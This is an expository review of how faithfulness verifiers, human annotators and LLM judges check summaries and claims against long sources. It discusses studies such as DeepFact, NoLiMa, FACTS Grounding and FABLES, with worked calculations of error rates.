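A verifier whose error rates differ between copied and paraphrased text can rank two summarisers in the wrong order. Suppose one summariser mostly copies and 4 per cent of its claims are unfaithful, while the other paraphrases and 3 per cent of its claims are unfaithful. On copied text, the verifier catches half of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the faithful ones. On paraphrased text, it catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 8 per cent. It would flag 4.9 per cent of the first summariser's claims and 10.5 per cent of the second's,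 although the second is more faithful.

Godbole and Jia compared verifiers' rankings of systems with rankings from human labels, using eight datasets with output from at least six systems. They report that GPT-4-turbo disagreed with the human labels on 26 per cent of system pairs and MiniCheck-7B on 20 per cent. In these cases, the verifier either found a statistically significant difference where the labels showed none or missed one that the labels showed. No verifier rated the significantly worse system as significantly better. A researcher relying on a verifier could therefore report an improvement that doesn't exist or dismiss a real one.

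The length of the source also matters, because some verifiers can read only a few hundred words at a time. They split a document into pieces and approve a claim if any one piece supports it. Godbole and Jia made MiniCheck-7B read documents in pieces of 500 tokens, although it could have read them whole. On documents of more than 500 words, it approved 6 per cent fewer claims on average. The change was largest for claims whose wording matched text in several pieces. On eight of 11 datasets, more than a tenth of these claims went from approved to rejected. Such verifiers therefore rate a summary that connects distant parts of a document as less faithful than one that follows a single passage.

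Godbole and Jia assumed that the human labels were correct, and they list this as a limitation. Some of the errors they attribute to verifiers may be annotators' mistakes.

### Annotators who average

Most summary benchmarks use the rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, but many of them asked annotators for only one verdict per summary. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether annotators had followed the rule.

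Zhang and colleagues had five open language models judge every sentence in four benchmarks, then combined the verdicts in two ways. The strict rule gives a summary its lowest sentence score, and the other rule gives it the average. If two of three sentences are faithful, the summary scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under the average. On HaluEval and the part of AggreFact that excludes CNN/DailyMail, the human labels correlated better with the average for all five models. On the other two benchmarks, this was true for three of the five.

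The models' mistakes could also explain why the strict rule did worse, since one false alarm is enough to fail a summary. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes this would take, then labelled 492 sentences by hand. All five models made fewer mistakes than that, though the worst was wrong on up to 29 per cent of the sentences in one benchmark.

They also looked at summaries that had a "faithful" label although all five models had flagged a sentence.

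| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries with a sentence flagged by all five | Flagged sentences confirmed unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, CNN/DailyMail | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact, other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

This check is more convincing than the correlations because it identifies specific errors that the labels missed. The evidence for a general habit of averaging is weaker. On the benchmarks with mixed results, most differences between the two correlations were within the margin of error. The clearest statistical result comes from HaluEval, whose "faithful" summaries are the reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail. These often contain stray web page text, so the labels may reflect how the dataset was built more than how annotators think.

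Splitting a summary into sentences doesn't remove the problem entirely. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on two datasets, one of them part of LLM-AggreFact, in which people had labelled single sentences. They had the models judge the small claims within each sentence. The human labels again followed the average more closely than the strict rule.

The errors Zhang and colleagues found are labels that were too lenient, whereas most of the corrections by Seo and colleagues changed "not supported" to "supported". Both teams used CNN/DailyMail summaries from AggreFact, and their results probably differ because each method finds mainly one kind of error. Zhang and colleagues re-examined only summaries that people had accepted. Seo and colleagues prompted their models to count a statement as supported if the document strongly implied it, so the models would have disagreed mostly with stricter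 annotators. Human labels can evidently be wrong in both directions, and neither study measures which kind of error is more common. A verifier is marked wrong for correctly rejecting a statement if the label is too lenient, and for correctly accepting one if the label is too strict.

### Experts as auditors

Better-qualified annotators don't necessarily solve the problem. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) recruited specialists with PhD-level training to check AI-written research reports. Each specialist had published in the field and proposed the research questions, and chose the reports they felt most confident about. Their batches contained hidden test claims with known answers. Some were real claims that their cited source supported, and the rest were sentences the researchers had altered to introduce an error, for example by turning a finding about one group into a general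 one.

Working alone, the specialists were right on 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims. Only 23 of the 143 claims were supported, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84 per cent. At least 33 of the specialists' 56 errors must have been on altered claims.

The specialists then took part in three rounds of auditing. In each round, an AI agent searched the literature and gave its own verdicts with reasons. Where the agent disagreed with the current label, the specialist compared the two arguments and kept the better one. The specialists' accuracy rose to 80.4 per cent after the first round, 85.3 per cent after the second and 90.9 per cent after the third. The table shows what happened to the hidden claims in the first round.

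| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 44.8% |
| wrong | right | right | 22.4% |
| right | wrong | right | 13.3% |
| wrong | right | wrong | 5.6% |
| right | wrong | wrong | 2.8% |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 11.2% |

The agent was right on about 73 per cent of the claims. The specialists adopted most of its correct verdicts, and it misled them on only 2.8 per cent of the claims, so they ended the round more accurate than they or the agent had been alone. But when both had been wrong, the audit never corrected the mistake. An audit that starts from disagreements will miss errors that people and models share, and Seo and colleagues' method has the same weakness.

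Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are better auditors than one-shot labellers. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't separate the effect of auditing from other advantages. The specialists saw the same claims up to four times, had more total time for them, and worked with a stronger agent in each round. No comparison group rechecked its own labels without an agent. It is also unclear how well the result applies to natural errors, since most of the hidden claims contained planted ones.

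Auditing took much less expert time than labelling from scratch. Experts spent over 400 hours on the whole project, which covered 944 claims. On the test claims, the first labelling took about two-thirds of their time and the three audits took the rest, because the number of claims needing attention fell from 621 to 182.

The resulting benchmark is hard for verifiers designed for simpler facts. SAFE and VeriScore, which judge claims from short search snippets, were right on 55.9 and 52.5 per cent of the test claims, below the roughly 59 per cent a verifier would get by approving every claim. Huang and colleagues' own agent, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4 per cent at $1.16 per claim. It summarises the documents it finds and then asks detailed questions about each. The comparison favours it somewhat, because versions of the same agent had proposed the label changes in two of the three audit rounds.

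## Finding evidence in a long source

A verifier can process a whole news article. For a contract, a company report or a novel, the developer has to decide how much of the text to give the verifier. Even a verifier that assesses evidence perfectly will fail if the relevant passage is left out.

The table shows how much text each of the four common procedures would process to check 100 claims against a 100,000-token book, split into 256-token passages where necessary.

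| Procedure | Tokens read for 100 claims | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve three passages per claim | 77,000, after a small model has indexed the book | the search misses the passage that matters |
| Score every passage and keep the best score | 10 million, in about 39,000 short calls | one passage wrongly seems to support a false claim |
| Read the whole text for each claim | 10 million, in 100 long calls | the model overlooks or misuses evidence |
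| Check against a 5,000-token summary | 600,000, including one reading of the book | the summary omits or distorts a detail |

Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, used retrieval to adapt a metric for short texts to long ones:

1. A small model turns every sentence of the source and the summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each summary sentence, a program finds the three source sentences with the most similar embeddings.
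3. It adds the sentence before and the sentence after each of these, which gives three short passages.
4. The metric scores the summary sentence against each passage, and the program keeps the highest score.
5. The average over all summary sentences is the summary's score.

Searching for passages similar to the claim takes little compute, but it depends on the claim resembling its evidence. Suppose a claim from a novel's summary is that a woman forgave her father, and the evidence is a scene in which she lays a second place at the table. The search will probably return other scenes with the father instead.

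A model that reads the whole text doesn't have to search it for evidence, and a developer can save money by asking about many claims in one call. But the text has to fit in the context window, and reading time grows faster than length because most language models compare each token with the others. The small verifier described in *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) takes 10.9 milliseconds to process 8,000 tokens and 63 milliseconds to process 24,000, nearly six times as long for three times the text.

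A compressed version of the source can be a summary, an outline or a set of notes. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) presents a metric that focuses on the relationships between characters. Notes on such relationships would help a verifier check a claim about who is whose sister, but would be less useful for a claim about what someone was carrying when they left the house.

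*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) checks each claim twice, first against overlapping pieces of the source and then against the full text, using the first result as a guide. The reasoning is that a single pass over the full text can miss subtle contradictions, while a single piece can lack evidence that appears elsewhere in the source.

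### The best of 390 scores

SummaC keeps the highest score in each column of its table, which works for a news article of 30 sentences. On a book, the same rule approves almost anything. Suppose that a verifier, shown one passage and a false claim, wrongly finds support with probability *p*, and that its errors on different passages are independent. The claim passes if at least one of *n* passages seems to support it:

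probability of approval = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 100,000-token book divides into about 390 passages of 256 tokens. If p is 1 per cent, the probability is 1 − 0.99³⁹⁰, or about 98 per cent.

| Length of source | Passages | False claims approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 4 | 4% |
| 6,500 tokens | 25 | 22% |
| 32,000 tokens | 125 | 72% |
| 100,000 tokens | 390 | 98% |

To keep the false approval rate on the book at 5 per cent, the verifier could err on only one passage in about 7,600. A stricter threshold would lower the error rate, but it would also reject more true claims, and a threshold chosen on articles would be wrong for books.

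Real errors are not independent. On average, 3.9 passages will wrongly seem to support each false claim (390 × 0.01) regardless of how the errors are correlated, but correlation changes how those passages are distributed among the claims. If the verifier's errors came in blocks of ten neighbouring passages, there would be 39 independent chances to err instead of 390, and the false approval rate would be 32 per cent. If the verifier wrongly found support in 10 per cent of passages for a tenth of the false claims, and in none for the rest, the rate would be 10 per cent. If, for each false claim, it erred on either all passages or none, the rate would be 1 per cent.

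The most realistic case seems to be the one in which a few claims cause most of the errors. A claim that gets one detail of a long friendship wrong will resemble dozens of scenes, while a claim about a spaceship in a Victorian novel will resemble none. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, found that metrics were less reliable on claims similar in content to many parts of the source. Correlation therefore lowers the false approval rate, but the false claims that still pass are likely to be plausible.

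In Godbole and Jia's experiment, MiniCheck-7B approved fewer claims when it was given documents in pieces, which seems to contradict this calculation. But many of their documents would have filled only a few pieces, so there were few chances for a false match, and the loss of context mattered more. With hundreds of pieces, false approvals should make up a larger share of the errors.

Retrieval limits the number of passages the verifier checks, which gives it fewer chances to accept a false claim. With three passages and an error rate of 1 per cent on each, about 3 per cent of false claims pass. But the search picks the passages that most resemble the claim, and the verifier is most likely to make mistakes on these. If the error rate on them were 10 per cent, about 27 per cent of false claims would pass.

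Mujahid and colleagues tested six metrics with this combination of retrieval and best score on science-fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. They used GPT-4o to rewrite summaries in seven ways that should not affect whether the source supports them, such as swapping in synonyms or simplifying sentences, then checked whether the scores changed. MiniCheck-7B's scores changed least, although it had trouble with negations that preserved the meaning, especially in the legal texts. Adding more context around each retrieved sentence made most metrics more consistent, though the effect varied by field. The test measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a metric that rated every claim as supported would pass it.

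### Claims that no passage can settle

Some claims would defeat the best-score rule even if the verifier never misread a passage.

No single passage of a novel states a claim such as "she never confronts him", so a strict verifier finds no support and rejects the claim even when it is true. A lenient one might accept a scene in which she leaves the room without speaking, even if she confronts him two chapters later. The verifier should instead approve such a claim only if no passage shows a confrontation. But one mistake is then enough to reject a true claim, so a verifier that mistakes 1 per cent of passages for a confrontation would do so 98 per cent of the time in a novel of about 400 passages. In practice, a stronger model or a person could reread the flagged passages, since there would be only about four.

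Verifying a claim about change, such as "he gradually comes to trust her", requires at least one early scene of distrust and a later scene of trust. A verifier that scores passages separately may find both, but neither alone supports the whole claim, and the scores do not indicate which scene came first.

Later events can also overturn a statement. For example, a letter in chapter 3 of a novel reports that a brother has drowned, but he comes home in chapter 30. The letter gives the claim that he drowned a nearly perfect score, and nothing in chapter 30 can lower the maximum. Contracts raise the same problem when an amendment replaces an earlier clause. Giving priority to the last relevant passage would fix both examples but would fail on a novel with flashbacks or a character who lies near the end.

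A model that reads the whole text could in principle check all of these claims. A summary works well for claims about change and reversal if it includes those events. It is poor evidence that something never happened, because a short summary leaves out most of what happens.

### Needle tests and NoLiMa

Developers often support claims about long context windows with a *needle-in-a-haystack* test. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks a question that the sentence answers. Many models get almost every question right. High scores are weak evidence that a model can verify claims about a book, because the answer in these tests is always present, sits in one place and is never overturned later in the text.

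The question also tends to repeat the needle's words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 90 per cent of the question's words in the original test also appear in the needle. In the test it introduces, the figure is 7 per cent. One needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House," and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks about Saxony, the state that contains Dresden.

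The haystacks consist of short extracts from ten books, with anything that suggested another answer removed. Each needle appeared at 26 positions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 12 models.

| Model | Up to 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 72.1 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 63.9 | 48.2 |
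| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 61.7 | 29.8 |

The first column slightly overstates performance at short lengths because it takes each question's best result from three of them. The decline is still large, and all four models accept at least 128,000 tokens.

Restoring shared words between the question and the source nearly removed the problem. When the question named the opera house, Llama 3.3 70B was right 98.5 per cent of the time at 32,000 tokens. On the Dresden type of question it scored 56.2 per cent, which rose to 93.1 per cent when the question listed four characters' names as possible answers. On the Saxony type, the list raised the score from 25.9 to 87.2 per cent. Guessing among four names would explain only a small part of these gains.

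Words that a question shares with irrelevant text can also mislead a model. When Modarressi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword, such as "Dresden", the longest text on which GPT-4o kept at least 85 per cent of its short-text score fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. When a claim is about a novel's main character, hundreds of irrelevant sentences contain her name, while the sentence that settles the claim may use only "she".

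Reasoning before answering helped but did not solve the problem. On the ten hardest pairs of question and needle, the score of OpenAI's o1 fell from 99.9 per cent on short texts to 31.1 per cent at 32,000 tokens. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The difficulty with wording also affects retrieval, whichever model then reads the retrieved passages.

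### LongDocFACTScore's labels

To test their metric, Bishop and colleagues had three systems each summarise 15 biomedical and 15 physical science papers. The papers came from collections averaging 3,209 and 6,515 tokens per paper, which is long only compared with news articles. Experts labelled three sentences from each summary as supported or not. The metric's scores matched human judgments better than the other metrics tested, including QuestEval and FactCC.

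The experts labeled each sentence without reading the papers. They saw only the two most similar passages, which a program had chosen by comparing embeddings, as the metric does. If the search missed the evidence, the expert and the metric would both label the sentence unsupported, and the test would count this as a success. The test therefore measures how well the metric judges retrieved passages, but does not measure whether retrieval works.

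A second dataset, LongEval, avoids this because its annotators considered whole articles. The metric also ranked first on LongEval, in a test on 40 summaries. Annotators agreed less on LongEval, where Krippendorff's alpha for whole summaries was 0.61, compared with 0.82 for the biomedical papers, whose annotators saw only passages. The two datasets had different annotators and summaries, which may explain some of the gap, but it is also easier to agree about two passages than about an article.

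### FACTS Grounding and its judges

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write long answers that stay within a given document. The benchmark has 1,719 prompts, half of them private. People wrote requests about documents on subjects such as finance, law and medicine, and avoided questions that require complex reasoning or interpreting the author's intent. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long but average only 2,500.

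Language models act as judges and read the full document. A response counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The first version of the benchmark averaged the verdicts of three judges. As with FActScore, a response could score higher by saying less, so the judges also decided whether each response met the request. A response that all three rated inadequate counted as inaccurate.

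*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version in December 2025, with the same prompts but two newer judges. Kaggle, a data science platform, runs the tests and holds the private prompts (Google DeepMind, *FACTS Benchmark Suite*, 2025). The table compares the judges' verdicts with human labels. The version 2 figures are calculated from the published precision and recall. The two versions used different test responses, so their error rates are not directly comparable.

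| Version | Judge | Ungrounded responses approved | Grounded responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| 1 | GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 17% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 32% | 27% |

These error rates are high for documents that are mostly short, and they depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o approved 94 per cent of ungrounded responses when it gave one verdict on the whole response, and 32 per cent when it had to label each sentence and quote the evidence. The researchers chose the best prompt for each judge using the same labelled responses they tested it on, so the judges may do slightly worse on new ones.

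If the version 2 error rates applied equally to every model, a model whose answers were all grounded would score about 78 per cent, and one whose answers were all ungrounded would score about 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9, GPT-5 with 69.6 and the newer Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0. These scores are close to the 78 per cent ceiling, so there may be little room left to measure improvement.

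At the low end, o3 scored 36.2 and o4-mini 29.3, both below the supposed floor. Inadequate responses may explain some of this, though in version 1 they lowered scores by only 1 to 5 points. The judges' error rates probably also vary with the model being judged, as Godbole and Jia found for other verifiers. The judges may also favour their own answers. In version 1, models rated their own answers about 3 per cent higher than other models' answers, and both version 2 judges are among the top three models.

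### SynClaimEval and claims made from summaries

Having people write thousands of claims about long documents would be expensive. *SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) uses GPT-4o to summarise each document in at most 1,000 words and write claims from the summary, an approach taken from CLIPPER. GPT-4o then makes false versions by adding unsupported details or contradicting the original claim. Annotators agreed with more than 97 per cent of the labels in a sample, though they checked only claims from documents cut to 4,096 tokens.

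The paper tests verifiers on 2,500 such claims and on two existing datasets. UniSummEval contains sentences from summaries of papers, reports, meetings and stories. FinDVer contains claims about financial reports, and checking them often requires evidence from several sections. The paper reports F1 scores and does not label the unit of length.

| | SynClaimEval | UniSummEval | FinDVer |
|---|---|---|---|
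| Average length of source | 4,921 | 3,903 | 39,866 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

GPT-4o's 0.97 is probably too high, since GPT-4o wrote the claims. The claims also concern points important enough to appear in a short summary, and a verifier can find these more easily than passing details. GPT-4o did better on FinDVer's financial reports than on UniSummEval, whose sources are a tenth as long. But FinDVer has equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, while 92 per cent of UniSummEval's are supported, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of length.

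Elaraby and Maheswari also used synthetic claims to train verifiers, with source documents cut to 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. Training on longer documents generally produced better verifiers, but synthetic data improved less consistently on no training. Qwen's score on FinDVer, which uses very long reports, fell after synthetic training. Llama's score rose from 0.55 to 0.65 after training on synthetic claims together with ANLI, a set of short examples that MiniCheck also used. ANLI alone raised it to 0.61, more than half of that improvement.

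*LC-Eval* (Jubair, Omayrah and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to whole books in English and Arabic. GPT-4o summarises a book in pieces of 4,000 tokens, with the earlier summaries as context, and then writes a paragraph with up to five true or false claims. The English part has 400 paragraphs, and its books average 57,667 words. Three annotators checked the claims against the book. The English books come from Project Gutenberg, which distributes out-of-copyright works, so a model may have been trained on many of them.

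### Fast verification of long documents

Companies that use language models to answer questions from contracts or reports want to check each answer before the user sees it. Small verifiers are fast enough, but many read only about the first 8,000 tokens of a document. Liu and colleagues extended one verifier's limit to 32,000 tokens and tested it on 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports that averaged 17,500 tokens. A language model had inserted unsupported statements into half of the answers.

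| | Reads up to 32,000 tokens | Reads up to 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Documents cut short | 0% | 95% |
| Recall on unsupported content | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| F1 on unsupported content | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The longer window clearly helps, but the result is still poor. A recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.50 imply a precision of about 0.46, so the verifier misses almost half of the unsupported content, and more than half of what it flags is actually supported. The paper doesn't state whether these figures are calculated over words or whole answers. If they are calculated over answers, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.67.

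The short-window verifier's low recall is also odd. Liu and colleagues attribute it to evidence lying outside the window. But a verifier should reject a statement when it finds no support for it, so cutting the document should cause false alarms rather than missed errors. This verifier apparently accepts statements unless it finds evidence against them.

A separate experiment suggests why the longer window doesn't help more. The model could reliably predict a hidden word from an earlier mention up to about 2,000 tokens away, but struggled when the mention was more than 4,000 tokens away. A model can therefore accept 32,000 tokens without being able to connect statements at opposite ends of the text.

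The paper argues that checking a document in pieces often fails because evidence can span several sections and verdicts on different pieces can conflict. Both points are reasonable, but the experiments compare reading the full document only with reading a truncated version, so they don't show how well a verifier that checked every piece would do.

### Length and scattered evidence

Evidence is usually more spread out in a longer source, so a fall in accuracy could come from the length or the spread. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, isolated length by keeping all the evidence together at the start of the input, with filler between it and the question at the end. They used problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and also asked the models to recite the evidence word for word to check that they could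 find it.

When 1,000 general knowledge questions were padded with filler to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited the text perfectly for 970 of them, but its accuracy on the questions fell by 24.2 per cent. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank spaces, and when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, leaving the distance between evidence and question as the only change.

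The effect was usually smaller in larger models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the mathematics problems and 1 point on general knowledge, while Gemini gained 6 points on mathematics and lost 4 on general knowledge. Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on general knowledge, which is very different from the other results. The table also has identical figures for Claude on two tasks, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake.

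In NoLiMa, Modarressi and colleagues kept the needle within the last 2,000 tokens, close to the question, and lengthened the text before it. Accuracy on the harder questions still fell as the total length grew. More surrounding text, like greater distance, can therefore lower accuracy even when a single passage holds the answer.

None of these experiments tests claim verification directly, and none measures the effect of scattering evidence. Measuring it would require two versions of a text with the same length and the same evidence sentences, placed together in one and far apart in the other. Scattering probably matters, because it gives a verifier more opportunities to miss something. If a claim depends on five passages and the verifier finds each one 90 per cent of the time, independently, it finds all five only 59 per cent of the time.

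Du and colleagues also tried to remedy the problem by having the model recite the relevant evidence, then answer from a short prompt containing only the recited text and the question. This improved GPT-4o's results on another long-text benchmark by up to 4 per cent. The method works best when the evidence is short enough to recite. To check a claim that a character slowly loses faith over a whole novel, the model would have to choose among dozens of scenes, and the choice could decide the verdict.

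## FABLES: human and automatic checking of book summaries

To find out whether a verifier can check claims about a novel, researchers need labels from people who have read it. The average book in FABLES has about 121,000 tokens, which would take more than six hours to read at 250 words a minute. Paying people to read a book just to label its summaries is too expensive for most projects. Many people have already read the famous novels, but language models have probably been trained on those novels and their published summaries.

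Earlier work mostly avoided the problem. The main advice in the 2023 LongEval guidelines for human ratings of long summaries is to judge a summary piece by piece, because annotators agree more about single sentences or claims than about a whole summary. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) follows this advice. Judging is easier this way, but someone still has to know the source. BooookScore (2023) measures the coherence of book summaries, which a judge can assess without opening the book, so a well-organised summary of events that never happen in the novel could score well. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) used 340,000 existing reader reviews of 600 new books, but to rate the books themselves rather than summaries of them.

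### Readers who had already finished the book

Kim and colleagues recruited 14 readers on Upwork, a freelance platform, then asked which recent books they had read and bought 26 of the titles. The collection therefore reflects the readers' tastes, and 12 of the 26 are at least partly romances. The paper describes the books as fiction from 2023 or 2024, but its list includes a nonfiction book, *The Wager*, and two novels from 2020 and 2022.

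Even a recent book's content may overlap with a model's training data. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo judged claims without being given any of the text. It accepted about half of the true claims about *The Wager*, which recounts a real shipwreck, and about the 2023 novel *Weyward*. For the other 24 books, it accepted between 5 and 33 per cent.

Five models each summarised every book. Each model summarised the book in chunks, then merged neighbouring summaries until one remained, averaging about 600 tokens. GPT-4 split each summary into claims that name every character and, where possible, give the time, place and cause. Kim and colleagues compared 100 of the claims with the summaries and found no added or incorrect information. In a sample of 20 summaries, about 4 per cent of the sentences had no corresponding claim, and most of those sentences were generic.

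A reader who could search the book's text then labelled each claim as faithful, partly supported, unfaithful or impossible to verify. The readers also gave reasons and quoted evidence where they could. Labelling the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and paid $200. Labelling all 3,158 claims cost $5,200, or $1.65 per claim.

Kim and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. For two of the 26 books, a second reader labelled 115 of the same claims and agreed with the first on 91 per cent (kappa 0.62). Each label for the other 24 books comes from a single reader. They also compared the first and last summaries that a reader had labelled for each of five books. Across these pairs, 46 claims appeared in both summaries, and the reader had given each claim the same label both times. This shows that the readers were consistent, but they could still have repeated the same misreading.

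### Faithful claims by model

The table gives the results for early 2024. All five models are now obsolete.

| Summariser | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 16% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 13% | 11% | 4% |
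| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 17% | 11% | 3% |

The figure for Claude 3 Opus leaves out two books whose partial summaries the model refused to merge because they did not seem to belong to the same story. With those books included, 89 per cent of its claims were faithful. The models read the books in chunks of very different sizes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the model. Large chunks were apparently not enough to make a summary faithful, since GPT-4 did as well with small chunks as GPT-4 Turbo did with most of a book at once.

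FABLES reports that only four of the 130 summaries contained only faithful claims. Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful summariser, wrote none of them, so it would have scored zero under the rule that one error fails the whole summary. Partly supported claims outnumbered unfaithful ones by 417 to 248, so designers of a benchmark that labels every claim true or false must decide how to label a large group of claims that are neither.

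### What the unfaithful claims got wrong

Kim and colleagues sorted 205 unfaithful claims by subject and by the reasoning needed to reject them. A claim could have several labels, and the percentages are shares of the labels.

| Subject of the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| State of a character, relationship or place | 38.6% |
| Event | 31.5% |
| Cause or effect | 11.2% |
| The book as a whole, such as its themes or structure | 11.2% |
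| A character's thoughts or feelings | 7.5% |

One claim about a state is that Roman Kitt, a journalist in the fantasy novel *Divine Rivals*, is under pressure from his father to join the family business. The reader rejected it because the father bribes people to get Roman his dream job. That scene doesn't mention the family business, so a verifier has to infer that a father who pays for one career is not pushing his son into another.

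One claim about an event, from a summary of *Yellowface*, is that Athena's mother discovers that June has sold Athena's manuscript and confronts June. The reader objected that this confrontation never happens, which no single passage can prove.

Of the claims that readers rejected, 50.2 per cent required indirect reasoning and 36.8 per cent required one direct step. The rest depended on subjective judgment or on information from outside the story. "Indirect" covers claims that require a chain of inferences and claims rejected because the book doesn't support them. In a separate count, lack of support was the reason for 19 per cent of rejections. The boundary between "unfaithful" and "can't verify" is therefore unclear in FABLES, much like the one between "refuted" and "not enough information" in FEVER.

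### Automatic raters

Kim and colleagues then tested whether a language model could replace the readers. They chose seven books of under 125,000 tokens and dropped the claims labelled as partly supported or impossible to verify, which left 654 faithful and 69 unfaithful claims. The 143 dropped claims were probably harder to judge than average, so the results may somewhat overstate how well models can check claims.

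The model received one claim at a time and had to answer "true" or "false". Depending on the setup, it was given no evidence, the reader's quotations, five passages of up to 256 tokens retrieved by matching words in the claim, or the whole book.

| Evidence | Model | Unfaithful claims caught | Faithful claims accepted | F1, unfaithful | F1, faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 75% | 19% | 16.7 | 30.5 |
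| Reader's quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 52% | 25.9 | 67.5 |
| Retrieved passages | GPT-4 Turbo | 57% | 67% | 24.9 | 77.9 |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 41% | 93% | 38.6 | 93.2 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 95% | 58.2 | 95.5 |

The F1 scores come directly from the paper. The other percentages in the first three rows are averages of its figures for each book, and those in the last two rows are calculated from its counts of verdicts.

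A program that rejected every claim would have an F1 of 17.4 on unfaithful claims, and GPT-4 Turbo without evidence did no better. Claude 3 Opus with the whole book did best, but it still approved 41 per cent of the unfaithful claims. It caught 41 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 31 faithful ones, so more than two-fifths of its flags were wrong. The test cost about $1,070, or nearly $1.50 per claim, close to the cost of the human labels.

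Given the whole book, GPT-4 Turbo also labeled as faithful 24 of the 28 unfaithful claims that Claude 3 Opus had missed. These claims may be especially hard, since three-quarters of Claude's misses required indirect reasoning. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because in most cases only one person had read the book and judged the claim.

### Why the readers' quotations did badly

GPT-4 Turbo's balanced accuracy was about 68 per cent with quotations chosen by someone who knew the book and 62 per cent with passages retrieved by matching words. With the quotations, it caught many more unfaithful claims, but it also rejected almost half of the faithful ones. Its F1 score with the quotations was lower on faithful claims and almost the same on unfaithful ones, so F1 makes the retrieved passages look better than they were.

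Most of the false alarms probably occurred because the quotations were too short. They averaged about 200 tokens, while the retrieved passages came to more than 1,100. The claims always name the characters, but a quotation may contain only "she" and "him", which the reader who chose it could interpret but GPT-4 Turbo could not. Adding the paragraphs around each quotation would be an obvious remedy.

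Some claims have no good supporting quotation. One reader could tell immediately whether it was true that "the book grapples with the scars of colonialism" but struggled to find a passage that proved it. Another felt they could cite 20 or 30 passages for some broad claims. A third said the accurate citation for a claim about an author's style would be the whole book. An evidence score like FEVER's would make little sense for these claims. They were hard to check even against the whole book, and claims about matters other than the story were the largest group of errors by Claude 3 Opus, at 23 per cent.

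### Omissions and overweighted endings

The readers also commented on each summary as a whole, and many of their complaints were about problems that a list of claims cannot show. One reader wrote that most of the claims in a GPT-4 summary were true but added, "If I hadn't read the book, I would not understand this summary."

| Complaint | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral |
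|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits something important | 52% | 81% | 65% | 85% | 65% |
| Of these, an important event | 33% | 58% | 38% | 65% | 38% |
| Gets the order of events wrong | 33% | 36% | 46% | 50% | 62% |
| Gives too much space to minor matters | 21% | 35% | 19% | 31% | 46% |

Every row, including the second, is a share of all summaries. The figures are minimums because the comments were free-form, and a reader who didn't mention an omission may not have thought of it. The ranking also differs from the faithfulness ranking. GPT-4 Turbo had a higher share of faithful claims than Mixtral, but readers complained about omissions in more of its summaries. One summary of *Divine Rivals* left out that the heroine's rival and her anonymous pen pal are the same person.

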